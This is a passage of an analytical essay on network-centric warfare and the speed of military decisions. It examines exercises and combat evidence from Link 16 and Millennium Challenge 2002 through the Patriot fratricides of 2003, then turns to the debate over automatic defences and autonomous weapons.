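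In *1997 Congressional Hearings*, Cebrowski (1997) argued for more speed because a force normally stops between actions to decide what to do next, and the enemy can recover during these stops. If commanders on the scene could plan and fight at the same time, he argued, the stops would be shorter and the enemy would have less chance to regain the initiative.

The last step is *lock-out*, in which early, rapid actions leave the opponent with no useful options. Suppose a defender can save its position by dispersing its aircraft, which takes six hours, hiding its missile launchers, which takes 12, or bringing a reserve division across a river, which takes 24. An attacker who bombs the runways after five hours, the launchers after ten and the bridges after 20 removes all three options, but one who strikes them at seven, 14 and 28 hours removes none. Small gains in speed can therefore matter a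 great deal, but mainly when they beat a deadline. Alberts and colleagues thought lock-out could help end wars quickly but called this hypothesis "still unproven".

Most of the chain concerns what happens inside one's own force. In *Network-centric Warfare*, Smith (2001) complained that many accounts concentrated on the network and its technology, and proposed judging networking by its effect on would-be enemies.

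### Metcalfe's law and the video recorder

Network-centric writers took their arithmetic from the computer industry. *Metcalfe's law*, named after Robert Metcalfe, one of the inventors of the Ethernet system for linking computers, holds that a network's value grows roughly with the square of the number of users. The reasoning is that each of n users can pair with n − 1 others. Dividing by two avoids counting every pair twice:

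possible links = n(n − 1)/2

Ten units have 45 possible links and 100 units have 4,950, or 110 times as many. Alberts and colleagues counted each direction separately, which doubles both figures. The number of links grows quadratically, which is much slower than the exponential growth they described.

A link between two units is useful only if one knows something the other needs, so linking a submarine crew to a field kitchen would add little. Links also take up attention, because someone has to read what arrives. Suppose each unit sends one report an hour to every other unit, and a report takes a minute to read. With ten units, an officer spends nine minutes of every hour reading. With 100, he would need 99 minutes. If he can spare only 30 and picks reports at random, he has about a 70 per cent chance of missing the one that matters. Software can filter the reports, but someone has to write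 the filter before knowing which report will matter.

A network can also make one mistake look like a consensus. If nine scouts observe independently and each is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority will be right 90 per cent of the time. If eight of them repeat the first one's report, the majority will be right only 70 per cent of the time, but an officer counting the messages will see nine scouts in agreement.

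The other borrowed idea was *increasing returns*. The economist Brian Arthur defined this in *Increasing Returns and the New World of Business* (Harvard Business Review, 1996) as the tendency of whatever is ahead to get further ahead. Cebrowski and Garstka gave the example of video recorders. As more people bought VHS recorders, shops stocked more VHS tapes, which gave the next buyer a reason to choose VHS too. Sony's rival format, Betamax, was eventually locked out of the home market.

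This appealed to military planners because it implied that a small early success might grow by itself. To some extent it can. Each air-defence radar that an attacker destroys makes the next raid safer, so the next raid can destroy more. But video recorders are a weak example of the advantage of acting first, because Betamax went on sale about a year before VHS. VHS suited buyers better and overtook it. VHS tapes held two hours, while early Betamax tapes held only one, too short for a feature film.

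### Taiwan and the air-defence study

Route Fifty notes that the 1998 article's military examples included the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96. China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan and held exercises to influence the island's elections, and the United States sent two aircraft carriers with their escorts. According to Alberts and colleagues, the American admiral in charge and his subordinates used e-mail, graphics and video conferences to cut their planning time from days to hours. Cebrowski believed that forces near a crisis could use such speed to close off an enemy's options and "stop something before it starts". With the carriers in place, China could no longer expect to attack Taiwan without also fighting the US Navy.

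It is unclear how much the saved hours mattered. One carrier had to sail from the Persian Gulf, which took days no matter how quickly the staff planned, and nobody has shown that China intended to invade. China also spent the next two decades acquiring weapons that could keep American carriers at a distance, so if the United States closed off an option in 1996, it did so only temporarily.

Cebrowski showed Congress a second example, a Joint Staff analysis of attacks with the HARM, an American missile that homes in on the signals of air-defence radars. Enemy operators can protect themselves by switching their radars off. This leaves them unable to guide their own missiles, but the missiles survive. The analysts compared three cases:

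1. With the equipment of the time, the HARM suppressed the air defences but destroyed few sites.
2. With modern digital links between sensors and aircraft, it destroyed considerably more, but the effect at the start of the campaign was still limited.
3. When other weapons joined the network, among them the Army's ground-launched missiles, the attackers destroyed nearly all the sites, many of them early.

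Alberts and colleagues argued that an enemy who loses half of something important at the outset also loses his strategy, and that this "stops wars". Their analysis is weak support for such a broad claim. The third case added weapons as well as links, so it cannot show how much the network contributed. The second case comes closer to isolating the network, but its early effect was small, and lock-out depends on that early effect. Also, a government that has lost its air defences can still hide its army and fight on.

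### Shock and Awe

Harlan Ullman and James Wade (1996), in *Shock and Awe*, had already proposed another way to win quickly. They wanted to break the enemy's will to resist by combining near-complete knowledge of him with speed, skilful execution and control over what he could perceive. One of their models was Japan's surrender after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they hoped to get a comparable effect from non-nuclear weapons. Network-centric warfare shared some of these elements. World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* describes it as a vision of American supremacy through superior information and the power to kill from a distance, and Alberts and colleagues discussed shock and awe alongside lock-out.

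A commander who is locked out may think clearly but has nothing useful to do because his bridges are down, whereas a commander in shock still has his bridges but cannot organise himself to use them. A historian could test for lock-out by working out what the losing side could still have done, but would need evidence of what its leaders were thinking to test for shock.

In either case, ending the war usually requires someone on the losing side to decide to surrender and to get the order to the troops, which is hard for a panicking government whose telephones no longer work. An opponent who sees lock-out coming also has a reason to use his options while he still has them. Vulnerable nuclear missiles had created the same incentive.

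### Objections and replies

Supporters of the theory relied heavily on business examples. In Washington Technology's *just-in-time warfare* (1997), a Pentagon official named Buchholz cited Wal-Mart, which used computers to restock its shops quickly with whatever was selling, and called the parallels "very, very similar to warfighting". In *War Isn't A Rational Business*, a reply to the 1998 article, Hammes objected to using business studies to support the claim that information systems would dominate war. A shop can count its stock accurately because nobody disguises it, but an enemy disguises his tanks and attacks the systems used to count them.

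Alberts and colleagues called it a "dangerous oversimplification" to say that what is good for business is good for the Defense Department, and treated business cases as a source of hypotheses for the services to test. This is reasonable, but they drew most of their cases from successful companies, so readers cannot tell how many others built similar networks and failed. Some business lessons also fail under attack. Their book praised Dell, the computer maker, for holding as little as 11 days' stock of some components, but an army needs spare stock because its enemy will try to cut its supply lines.

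A second group of objections concerned people. AFCEA recalls an early critique by Thomas Barnett of the Naval War College, who asked how well the theory would work against near-equal opponents and in operations other than war. He also warned that a shared picture could overload commanders with information. Others feared that it would tempt generals to direct platoons, much as radio had tempted Hitler to direct distant armies. Alberts and colleagues expected instead that better-informed juniors would need less detailed orders, which would give their superiors time to look ahead. The Office of Force Transformation also wanted decisions to be made at lower levels. In an extract reprinted as *Implementation of Network-Centric War (NCW)* (2006), it described network-centric warfare as primarily a matter of human behaviour. The equipment lets generals either delegate or interfere, so the result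 depends on their restraint.

Enemies can also attack the network. Cebrowski told Congress that dependence on information technology was "precarious" without good security, because a network is "intolerant of weak links". If an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of breaking into each unit's computers, independent of the others, he has about a 10 per cent chance of getting into at least one of ten units, and a 63 per cent chance with 100. Alberts and colleagues admitted that nobody knew whether networking would make American forces more or less vulnerable. They wanted the services to test proposed systems with information attacks.

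### Acting quickly on wrong information

Alberts and colleagues explicitly denied that network-centric warfare would eliminate the fog of war, meaning uncertainty about what is happening, though World Politics Review recalls it as a "tempting promise" to do so. They accepted that war would always involve fog and friction, but in their chapter on command they wrote as if networks would largely solve the problem. They predicted that commanders would no longer need to concentrate on hedging defensively against uncertainty, and that plans could consider fewer factors because a well-connected force would adjust as it went along.

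Hedges, such as a second source of data, protect a commander whose information turns out to be wrong. In June 1980, American officers recognised a false missile alarm partly because NORAD's screens, which received their data by another route, showed nothing unusual. If every command post had worked from one shared picture, the false missiles might have appeared on all the screens. A network could also have let the officers compare independent sensors within seconds, but only if its designers had kept the sensors' reports separate and visible.

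Better information can make a force either faster or more accurate. In NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, which Alberts and colleagues counted as a success, planners used it for accuracy, taking some extra time to check and recheck 338 aim points to avoid killing civilians.

The book discusses one danger of speed, that a force might start responding to its own actions instead of the enemy's. Alberts and colleagues agreed that speed could sometimes be harmful, but answered in a single paragraph that networks let commanders go faster when appropriate without forcing them to. Barnett was blunter, warning that the pursuit of speed of command could lead American forces to shoot first and ask questions later. The reply that nobody has to go faster is convincing when a commander has time to spare, but less so when his superiors expect the quickest response the equipment allows or when he fears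 that the enemy is about to fire.

Alberts and colleagues also wrote that the pace of activities such as online trading now depended on the act of deciding and on "the speed of thought", and was no longer limited by distance or the wait for data. They did not conclude that people should leave the cycle, and they denied that network-centric warfare meant turning the battle over to the network. But when sensors and messages take only seconds, human judgement is the main delay left to cut.

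## Tests of networked speed in exercises and combat

Advocates of network-centric warfare could cite one large, well-measured comparison. In the mid-1990s, the US Air Force flew more than 12,000 training sorties to measure how much a data link called Link 16 helped its F-15 fighters. Gonzales, Hollywood and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, later tried to explain the results in *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005).

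### Fighters with a data link

Some of the F-15s had Link 16 and voice radio, while others had only voice radio. In every engagement, an AWACS radar aircraft directed them against opponents who had no data link. The fights ranged from two against two to eight F-15s against 16 opponents. The table shows how many opponents the F-15s "shot down" for each F-15 lost.

| Conditions | Voice radio only | Voice radio and Link 16 | Improvement |
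|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 | 2.6 times |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 | 2.6 times |

In daylight, shooting down 31 opponents cost ten F-15s without the link and about four with it.

Controllers could pass on at most three aircraft positions every ten seconds by radio. A fight between two groups of four, plus the AWACS, involves nine aircraft, so describing each of them once took 30 seconds. A jet flying at 300 metres per second covers three kilometres in ten seconds, and RAND treated positions more than ten seconds old as nearly useless. Link 16 can carry 128 positions a second and shows them on a screen, so pilots no longer had to build a picture in their heads from what they heard.

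Pilots told RAND that the link let them spend less time working out where everyone was, which left more time to decide what to do, and that it let them use better tactics. Without the link, half of the F-15 pilots flew as wingmen, guarding their leaders against attackers the leaders might not have noticed. With it, a wingman could see that no attacker was near and join the attack. Pilots could also chase an opponent towards other F-15s waiting with their radars off. An attacking wingman adds firepower even if neither he nor his leader decides any faster, so a good part of the improvement may have come from awareness alone.

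RAND could not measure how large that part was, because the Air Force had not recorded what the pilots decided or how long they took. The researchers formally interviewed two pilots and discussed their findings with four others. They scored "awareness" at 0.45 without the link and 0.91 with it, but calculated both figures from a model of one engagement. The scores for decisions, 0.2 and 1.0, were based on which tactics the available information would permit. RAND concluded that the case validated the network-centric hypothesis, but conceded that it did not conclusively prove that pilots decided better or earlier. The Office of Force Transformation, which promoted the theory, commissioned the study, and John Garstka, one of the theory's originators, monitored it.

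The kill ratios are still strong evidence that sharing good information wins air fights. They fit the earlier example of the radar operator with a better sensor, who could decide sooner without making more mistakes. They do not show that acting on less information would have helped, or what happens when both sides have a data link.

### The Stryker brigade

In a second 2005 study, RAND researchers compared the US Army's first Stryker brigade, named after its eight-wheeled armoured infantry carriers, with light infantry that had no comparable digital network. The brigade had attacked a mock town at the Army's training centre at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in May 2003. The light infantry took at least 24 hours to make an important command decision and suffered about ten casualties for every enemy casualty. The Stryker brigade took about three hours and suffered about one casualty for every enemy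 casualty.

These differences are even larger than those in the air, but the comparison is much weaker because the Stryker brigade also had armour and could drive where light infantry mostly had to walk. It had a large reconnaissance unit, drones and more intelligence analysts as well. More scouts would probably have let its commander decide sooner even with ordinary radios, and armoured vehicles save lives whatever the commander decides. The RAND researchers recognised that the vehicles and the new organisation had contributed. To isolate the network's effect, the Army would have had to repeat the attack with the same brigade and the network switched off.

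The brigade went to Iraq later that year. According to Nextgov's *A rough ride for battlefield systems* (2005), Army analysts who studied its experience there found problems with the speed of its command systems and their ability to work together, and the computers overheated.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The most famous test was Millennium Challenge 2002, an exercise that Congress required and US Joint Forces Command ran in July and August of that year. Its first version ended with the simulated sinking of much of the American fleet in the Persian Gulf. The exercise cost $250 million, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged war game exposed US vulnerability low tech warfare* (2024). The official *Millenium Challenge 2002 final report* counts more than 13,500 participants at 25 locations, some in real units in the field and many of them staff working with computer simulations.

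Joint Forces Command wanted to test three related ideas. *Rapid decisive operations* meant striking an enemy from several directions so quickly that it could not recover. *Effects-based operations* meant choosing each action for its effect on the enemy's behaviour, whether or not it destroyed much. *Operational net assessment* was a large shared body of knowledge about the enemy's armed forces, politics and economy, which commanders would use to decide where to strike. The Blue side represented the United States. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led the Red side, which represented a Gulf state.

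Van Riper had taken part in an earlier exercise, Unified Vision 2001, in which his side had 21 deeply buried missiles. The officials running it told him that Blue had destroyed them all, although Blue's commander had never known where they were. According to War on the Rocks, the officials had assumed that future American sensors would find such missiles. Joint Forces Command then reported to Congress that the exercise had supported its ideas. An exercise run this way cannot test whether better information produces victory, because the officials have assumed that one side has that information.

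In 2002 Blue knocked out Red's modern communications and expected Red's commander, Van Riper, to switch to telephones that Blue could monitor. Van Riper instead used motorcycle couriers and launched his aircraft with light signals, as pilots had done in the Second World War. He had also made sure his subordinates understood his aims well enough to act by themselves, so Red needed few messages once an operation had begun. In *The US military rigged a war game*, Andrew Cockburn quotes Van Riper's phrase for this approach, "In command and out of control". The approach is close to the Marine Corps doctrine of commander's intent.

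Blue sent an ultimatum that amounted to a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and struck first, while the American ships were close to his shore. His Red force fired missiles from land, aircraft and boats while small boats packed with explosives attacked. Within minutes Red had sunk 16 ships by some accounts and 19 by others, including an aircraft carrier.

The attack worked by saturating the fleet's defenses. For example, a hypothetical fleet might be able to engage 40 missiles in the time available and stop nine out of ten of them. If 40 arrived together, four would hit, but if 80 arrived together, 44 would hit because the fleet couldn't engage the other 40. Van Riper therefore needed everything to arrive at once. He could arrange that beforehand with couriers, since the attack depended much more on an agreed time than on quick messages during the battle.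 If the game delivered the couriers' messages sooner than real motorcycles could, that would have helped him, but less than it would have helped a commander who had to keep changing his orders.

The officials returned the ships to the exercise and carried on. General Peter Pace, the second most senior American officer, defended this by saying that thousands of participants would otherwise have had nothing to do for the rest of it. Live troops were waiting to practise landings. Few people would have objected to the return of the ships alone, but the officials then told Red to switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could destroy them, forbade it to shoot at approaching troop aircraft, and made it reveal the positions of some units. Van Riper gave up command of Red partway through and later called the exercise rigged.

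A spokesman for Joint Forces Command said that the exercise had validated all the main concepts. But the command acknowledged in its own review that it had constrained Red's play to ensure a Blue victory, as Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* points out. Blue's eventual success therefore shows only that the staffs could operate the new procedures.

Van Riper set out his case in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon did not release, even in part, until 2024. He began with the limits on Red's play, but called his evaluations subjective and noted that his staff could not observe the effects of Blue's technical and procedural initiatives. The Spokesman-Review reports that his account contradicts parts of the 752-page official report.

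His attack is also limited as evidence, because it was a single trial in conditions that suited him. Blue's ships were near the coast, and because the exercise began in peacetime, civilian ships and aircraft around them restricted the use of automatic defences. But American ships sail in crowded waters near hostile coasts, so these conditions were hardly unfair. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World naval developments war game raises questions* (2002) described the result as conventional forces beating the futuristic ones the game was supposed to test.

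The attack most damages the idea of lock-out. Blue's threats gave Red a reason to fire its missiles before it lost them, and Blue's staff did not expect Red to. A faster network would have helped Blue only if someone had understood what Van Riper was about to do. On Osinga's and Richards's reading of Boyd, Red won because its orientation was better, and the speed of its communications does not easily explain the result.

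### Looking for Scuds in 1991

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired about 90 Scud ballistic missiles, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia, from lorries that could leave within minutes. Suppose a lorry drives away six minutes after firing, at 40 kilometres an hour. An aircraft that arrives 20 minutes after the launch must search about 270 square kilometres, because the lorry may be nine kilometres away. An aircraft that arrives after ten minutes has only about 22 square kilometres to search. Halving the delay reduces the area to about a twelfth, so absolute speed is very valuable for finding these launchers.

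Speed was not enough for coalition aircraft to hunt Iraq's mobile Scud launchers effectively in the 1991 Gulf War. According to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), patrolling aircrews saw a launch on 42 occasions but found a target to bomb on only eight. The coalition flew roughly 1,500 strikes against Scud-related targets, most of them fixed sites. Aircrews claimed to have destroyed about 80 mobile launchers, but the survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed even one. Iraqi crews hid under bridges and used convincing decoys, and some of the launchers that aircrews claimed were probably tanker lorries. The patrols may have made launching harder, since Iraq fired fewer missiles after the first ten days or so, though the rate rose again near the end of the war.

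American and allied forces searched western Iraq for Scuds again in 2003. They found none, and Iraq fired none. Investigators later concluded that Iraq no longer had any, so the absence of attacks is not evidence that faster targeting had solved the problem.

### Striking leaders in 2003

American commanders did attack other fleeting targets in 2003. *Operation Iraqi Freedom – By the Numbers* (2003), the US air command's summary, lists 156 strikes on "time-sensitive" targets, a category that included Iraqi leaders and suspected weapons of mass destruction. On 7 April, intelligence suggested Saddam Hussein was in a building in the Mansur district of Baghdad. A bomber already in the air dropped four large bombs about 12 minutes after its crew received the coordinates and about 45 minutes after the intelligence arrived.

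The bombs did not kill Saddam, but Human Rights Watch (2003), in *Off Target*, estimated that they killed 18 civilians. It found that the Americans had carried out 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders without killing any of their targets. Many of these strikes relied on satellite phone positions that were accurate only to within about 100 metres, a radius that covers three hectares and, in a city, can take in dozens of houses. The bombs landed within a few metres of the coordinates, but the phone could be a street away, and someone other than its owner might have been carrying it.

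The 2003 strikes are hard to compare directly with the Scud hunt, because a man in a building is a different target from a lorry in a desert, but identification was the weak point in both. In Mansur, the short kill chain left little time for a second source, and its speed could not correct the first. Cutting the delay from three hours to 45 minutes helps only if the target was there to begin with, so even instant strikes would fail nine times out of ten if the intelligence were right only once in ten.

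### What units at the front could see

The invasion force was the first large one whose commanders could follow many of their own vehicles on a digital map. Garstka told AFCEA that the network had improved information by a factor of 10 to 100. He also admitted that the picture of Iraqi forces was much less clear and was on a separate network. The maps could help keep friendly units from getting lost or shooting at each other, but they could not show a battalion an enemy that nobody had reported.

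*How Technology Failed in Iraq* (Talbot, 2004) describes an Iraqi attack on Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone's battalion at a bridge over the Euphrates on the night of 2 April 2003. Marcone had about 1,000 soldiers and expected at most one Iraqi brigade. Three brigades attacked from three directions, with several thousand soldiers and dozens of armoured vehicles, and he had no useful warning before they reached him. His battalion still won. Talbot also reports that higher headquarters had fast connections and a good view of the battlefield, while the units in front often had to stop and put up antennas to receive large files. Those units outran their links when they advanced quickly, so they had less information the faster they moved.

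This helps to explain why opinions of the network differed. In a briefing, the Office of Force Transformation quoted David McKiernan, the American land commander, who directed the campaign from a headquarters in Kuwait, as crediting the network with decisions "faster than any opponent". He could have been right about his own decisions even though Marcone learned where the Iraqis were by fighting them.

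In *Network-centric Operations*, Silbaugh (2005), an Air Force major who had worked on communications at the American headquarters for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, found a significant gap between the networks the theory required and those in service. He also noted, as advocates had acknowledged, that units depend more on the network as they coordinate more closely, so an error in it does more harm. Marcone's battalion could fight without the network, but a force designed to rely on it might not have been able to.

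### From faster strikes to the outcome of a war

The invasion reached Baghdad in three weeks, and supporters credited its speed with preventing a longer fight. Stephen Biddle disputed this in *Speed Kills?* (2007). The Iraqis, for instance, had weeks to prepare Iraq's southern oil fields for demolition but wired only a small fraction of the wells, which suggests that the fields survived because the Iraqis never seriously meant to destroy them, rather than because the Americans seized them quickly. As he had for 1991, Biddle gave more weight to poor Iraqi training and American weapons. If he is right, a slower advance might also have won, though nobody can test that directly.

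Iraq's government lost its means of organised resistance within a month, as lock-out was meant to ensure, but the war went on. About 140 American soldiers died before President Bush announced the end of major combat operations on 1 May 2003, and nearly 4,500 had died by the time American troops left in 2011. The insurgents had no headquarters or air defences whose early destruction would leave them without options. They could also wait, so the ability to strike within an hour was useful only once they had been identified. World Politics Review judged that network-centric warfare had not exactly failed, but that it rested on too simple a view of information, and that too much information could be as troublesome as too little.

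Afghanistan raises the same difficulty. AFCEA presented it as proof of the theory that special forces on the ground shared precise information with aircraft on an unprecedented scale. These links helped aircraft bomb the right targets quickly and helped topple the Taliban government in 2001, but the Taliban returned to power 20 years later.

Looking back after a decade, Gunderson (2009), in *Netcentric Warfare Revisited (NCW)*, judged the theory valid and blamed the US defence establishment for not practising it. American forces worked on several closed networks that did not connect to each other or to those of their allies, and bought equipment too slowly to keep up with commercial technology. He argued that Al Qaeda had applied the theory better. Its members used the ordinary internet, understood their leaders' purpose, and acted on it without detailed orders.

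Al Qaeda's example supports delegation and cheap communications more than speed. The group spent years preparing the attacks of September 2001, and its advantage was that its enemy did not know its plans. Gunderson's argument is also hard to falsify. If every disappointing result shows that the Americans were not truly network-centric, while a terrorist group without radars or a shared map counts as a success, hardly any evidence could count against the theory.

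Gunderson did reject Alberts and colleagues' prediction that the information age would reduce the fog and friction of war. He thought experience had shown the opposite, because people could now find huge amounts of relevant and accurate information but could not process it in time. His remedy was "smart push", in which the network sends each person the information most valuable at that moment, so nobody has to search for it. At the Euphrates bridge, the most valuable report would have been about two brigades that Marcone did not know to ask about, but a network could have sent it only if a sensor or scout had found them.

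## Automatic defences and the case for wider machine decision

A surprised battalion like Marcone's can recover over several hours, but a ship's crew under missile attack may have less than a minute to respond. In October 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with a few Soviet-made missiles, and over the next two decades navies built defences that could detect a missile and fire at it without waiting for a person. Apart from mines and some homing weapons, this was the first part of combat in which armed forces let machines decide when to fire. They had little choice given the short time available, and a computer could recognise the targets by fairly simple rules because few harmless objects fly straight at a warship just above the waves.

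### A budget of 50 seconds

Suppose an anti-ship missile flies at 300 metres a second, a few metres above the sea. The Earth's curve hides it from a ship's radar at first, and radar reflections from the waves may hide it for longer. If the ship detects it 15 kilometres away, the missile will arrive 50 seconds later.

The crew has less than the full 50 seconds to decide. If the ship must destroy the missile at least two kilometres away and its interceptors average 600 metres a second, an interceptor needs just over three seconds to cover that distance and must leave within 40 seconds of detection. If the radar takes eight seconds to confirm the track and the launcher takes five to prepare, the crew has 27 seconds to identify the object and decide whether to fire.

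A captain who wants time for a second shot has to fire the first one much sooner. The table allows five seconds to see whether the first shot hit and another five to prepare the next.

| Missile speed | Shots | Seconds until impact | Latest first launch, in seconds | Seconds left to identify and decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | One | 50 | 40 | 27 |
| 300 m/s | Two | 50 | 20 | 7 |
| 900 m/s | One | 17 | 11 | None (2 too few) |

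The assumptions about the ship are invented, but changing them moderately would not give anyone a comfortable margin. In seven seconds an officer can press a button but can hardly check whether the radar is right, and he would need 28 seconds to deal with four missiles one at a time if they arrived together. Even an instant decision would be too late to stop the faster missile.

Crews can also gain time without automation by detecting missiles earlier. If a radar aircraft is overhead and spots the slower missile at 60 kilometres, the crew has 200 seconds instead of 50.

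### What the operator can do

The US Navy began fitting Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun with its own radar, to ships in 1980. It is a last resort, effective only within about 1.5 kilometres, a distance that a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers in five seconds. In automatic mode, Phalanx searches for objects, classifies them as threats by their speed and course, and fires until the threat has gone, though the operator can order it to hold fire. In manual mode, it does the same but fires only when the operator presses a button.

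Phalanx does not check whether a target is friendly. In February 1991 the battleship *Missouri* released a cloud of metal strips to decoy an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on the escorting frigate *Jarrett* was in automatic mode and fired at the cloud, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*. But in 1987 two Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the frigate *Stark*, whose Phalanx was on standby.

Aegis, in service on American warships since 1983, links a powerful radar to missiles with a much longer range. Scharre (2018), a former Pentagon official, describes four modes in *Army of None*. In manual mode, people control the whole engagement. Semi-automatic mode and Auto SM automate more of the preparation, but a person must still act before Aegis launches anything. In Auto-Special, Aegis fires at whatever meets the crew's criteria unless someone stops it. Crews set these criteria in advance, using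 features such as speed, height and direction, so most of the human judgement comes before the attack.

A person in the loop does not guarantee a sound decision. In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Navy's investigation found that the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The ship's data correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members told the captain it was descending towards the ship.

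Patriot, the US Army's ground-based system, defends against aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it classifies targets and recommends which to engage, and an operator gives the command to fire. In automatic mode it fires unless the operator intervenes.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile diving on the battery. The system's criteria for such missiles were broad enough to cover many types, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery was also working alone, because the equipment that should have connected it to its headquarters had not arrived.

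The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on recognising typical threats and included little about threats specific to Iraq or how to spot false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. The crew did not know that, and waiting could have killed them if the object had been a missile.

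Ten days later, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot. Scharre says a false track of a ballistic missile had appeared on the crews' screens. An officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers from standby to readiness. He had not yet decided to fire, but because the battery was in automatic mode, two missiles launched immediately. In a third incident, between the two shootings, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar because he thought a hostile radar had locked on to him.

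In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, credited Patriot with substantial success in engaging nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. But coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in the same skies. Patriot's designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, so its operation was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

That trust suited one war better than another because the share of alarms that are false depends on the ratio of hostile missiles to friendly sorties. Suppose that a system recognises every hostile missile and mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. With nine missiles and 41,000 sorties, it raises nine correct alarms and about four false ones, so about three alarms in ten are false. With 900 missiles and 9,000 sorties, the same software with the same error rate raises 900 correct alarms and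 about one false one.

The task force recommended giving operators more control, which required new displays, software and training, and better identification and communications. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootings, doubted that training had improved enough. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) he argued that people are bad at watching a machine for long periods and then intervening at short notice, so a supervisor needs more expertise than someone who only follows the machine's prompts. Later experiments tested a similar concern, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily.

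### From interceptors to whole battles

By the time of the Patriot shootings, some officers expected the whole battlefield to become like missile defence. Thomas Adams, a retired US Army officer, made this case in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, published in the Army's journal *Parameters* in 2001. He predicted that military systems would become too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct, in surroundings too complex for people to follow. People might keep formal authority, but a force that insisted on controlling its machines directly could lose to one that did not. Adams wrote that armies might not want this change but probably could not avoid it.

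His four reasons are not equally good. Speed does rule out human control when a missile is five seconds away. Large numbers rule out approving every movement of every drone, but one person can still choose the target for a hundred of them. Complexity also counts against machine decision, because a situation too complicated for an officer to follow is also hard for a programmer to foresee.

In the late 2000s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried a different way to save time with a programme called Deep Green. It aimed to help an Army commander decide faster than the enemy by preparing options before he needed them. He would sketch a plan on a screen, and software would turn the sketch into detailed movements. A simulator called Blitzkrieg would generate possible futures, and another program, Crystal Ball, would compare them with incoming reports and warn the commander when a decision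 was approaching. If each side has three options at each of four stages, there are 9⁴, or 6,561, possible futures, far more than a staff could work through.

Deep Green was a decision support system, so the commander still made the choice. Preparing options early could even have given him longer to think. But Blitzkrieg was limited to futures that its rules allowed. In Millennium Challenge, for example, such a tool would have warned Blue about Van Riper's attack only if someone had already considered that Red might coordinate it by motorcycle courier. The Army never fielded the complete system.

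Robert Work, deputy defense secretary from 2014 to 2017, made machines central to a strategy he called the Third Offset. The first two offsets were efforts to counter an opponent's larger forces with technology: nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and precision weapons and stealth from the 1970s. Chinese military writers later studied both Deep Green and Work's strategy.

Work mostly proposed teams of people and machines. He liked the example of a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three computers beat grandmasters who also had computer help. He wanted software to advise commanders similarly, and uncrewed vehicles to fight beside crewed ones. He also wanted learning machines to respond to cyberattacks, jamming and missile salvos, which arrive too fast for people to handle. He said people should make decisions about lethal force, but that forces under attack at machine speed needed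 a machine to protect them. In 2016 he added that a rival might be more willing to delegate to machines, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete.

That last remark makes a limited exception open-ended, because a rival's willingness to delegate sets no particular deadline, whereas engineers can calculate the deadline set by an incoming missile. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 follows the same reasoning. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the doctrine states that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas.

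### Choosing whom to attack

The case for automatic ship defence depends on how much of the available time a human decision takes. A 20-second approval is almost three times as long as the seven seconds in the table. In the earlier Scud example, nearly all of the aircraft's 20-minute delay came from the flight, so removing a 20-second approval would have reduced the area to search by only about 5 per cent.

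The two tasks also differ in what a mistake costs. Let M be the harm from holding fire at a real threat, and E the harm from shooting at something harmless. Firing does less harm on average when the probability that the target is real exceeds

E/(E + M)

If an approaching contact could be either a missile that would kill 200 sailors or a friendly aircraft with a crew of two, the captain should fire if there is more than a 1 per cent chance that it is a missile. If it could be either the missile or an airliner with 290 people aboard, that chance must be above 59 per cent. In a strike like the one in Mansur, which killed an estimated 18 civilians, the attacker needs to be 78 per cent sure of the target if missing one chance at an enemy leader is as bad as losing five lives. Someone choosing whom to attack therefore often needs better identification than a ship's crew, and usually has more time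 to get it.

Identification is harder too. A ship's defences can identify a missile largely from its speed and course, but a lorry's speed and course do not show whether it carries ammunition or refugees. Even in air defence, simple rules failed when many friendly aircraft were in the air.

Some attacks do have short deadlines. Two tanks that meet at close range are both defending themselves, and the first to fire usually wins. An attacker may also have to hit a missile launcher before the launcher fires. These cases support faster aiming and perhaps automatic return fire, but they are a poor argument for letting a machine search a city for targets.

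Jamming is a better argument for autonomous attack than speed, because a drone that loses its radio link cannot receive human approval to strike. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can reportedly find and strike targets without a link. It also describes a swarm sent against a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. Whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks depends on what the person who approved the attack meant, which faster software would not resolve.

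### Directive 3000.09

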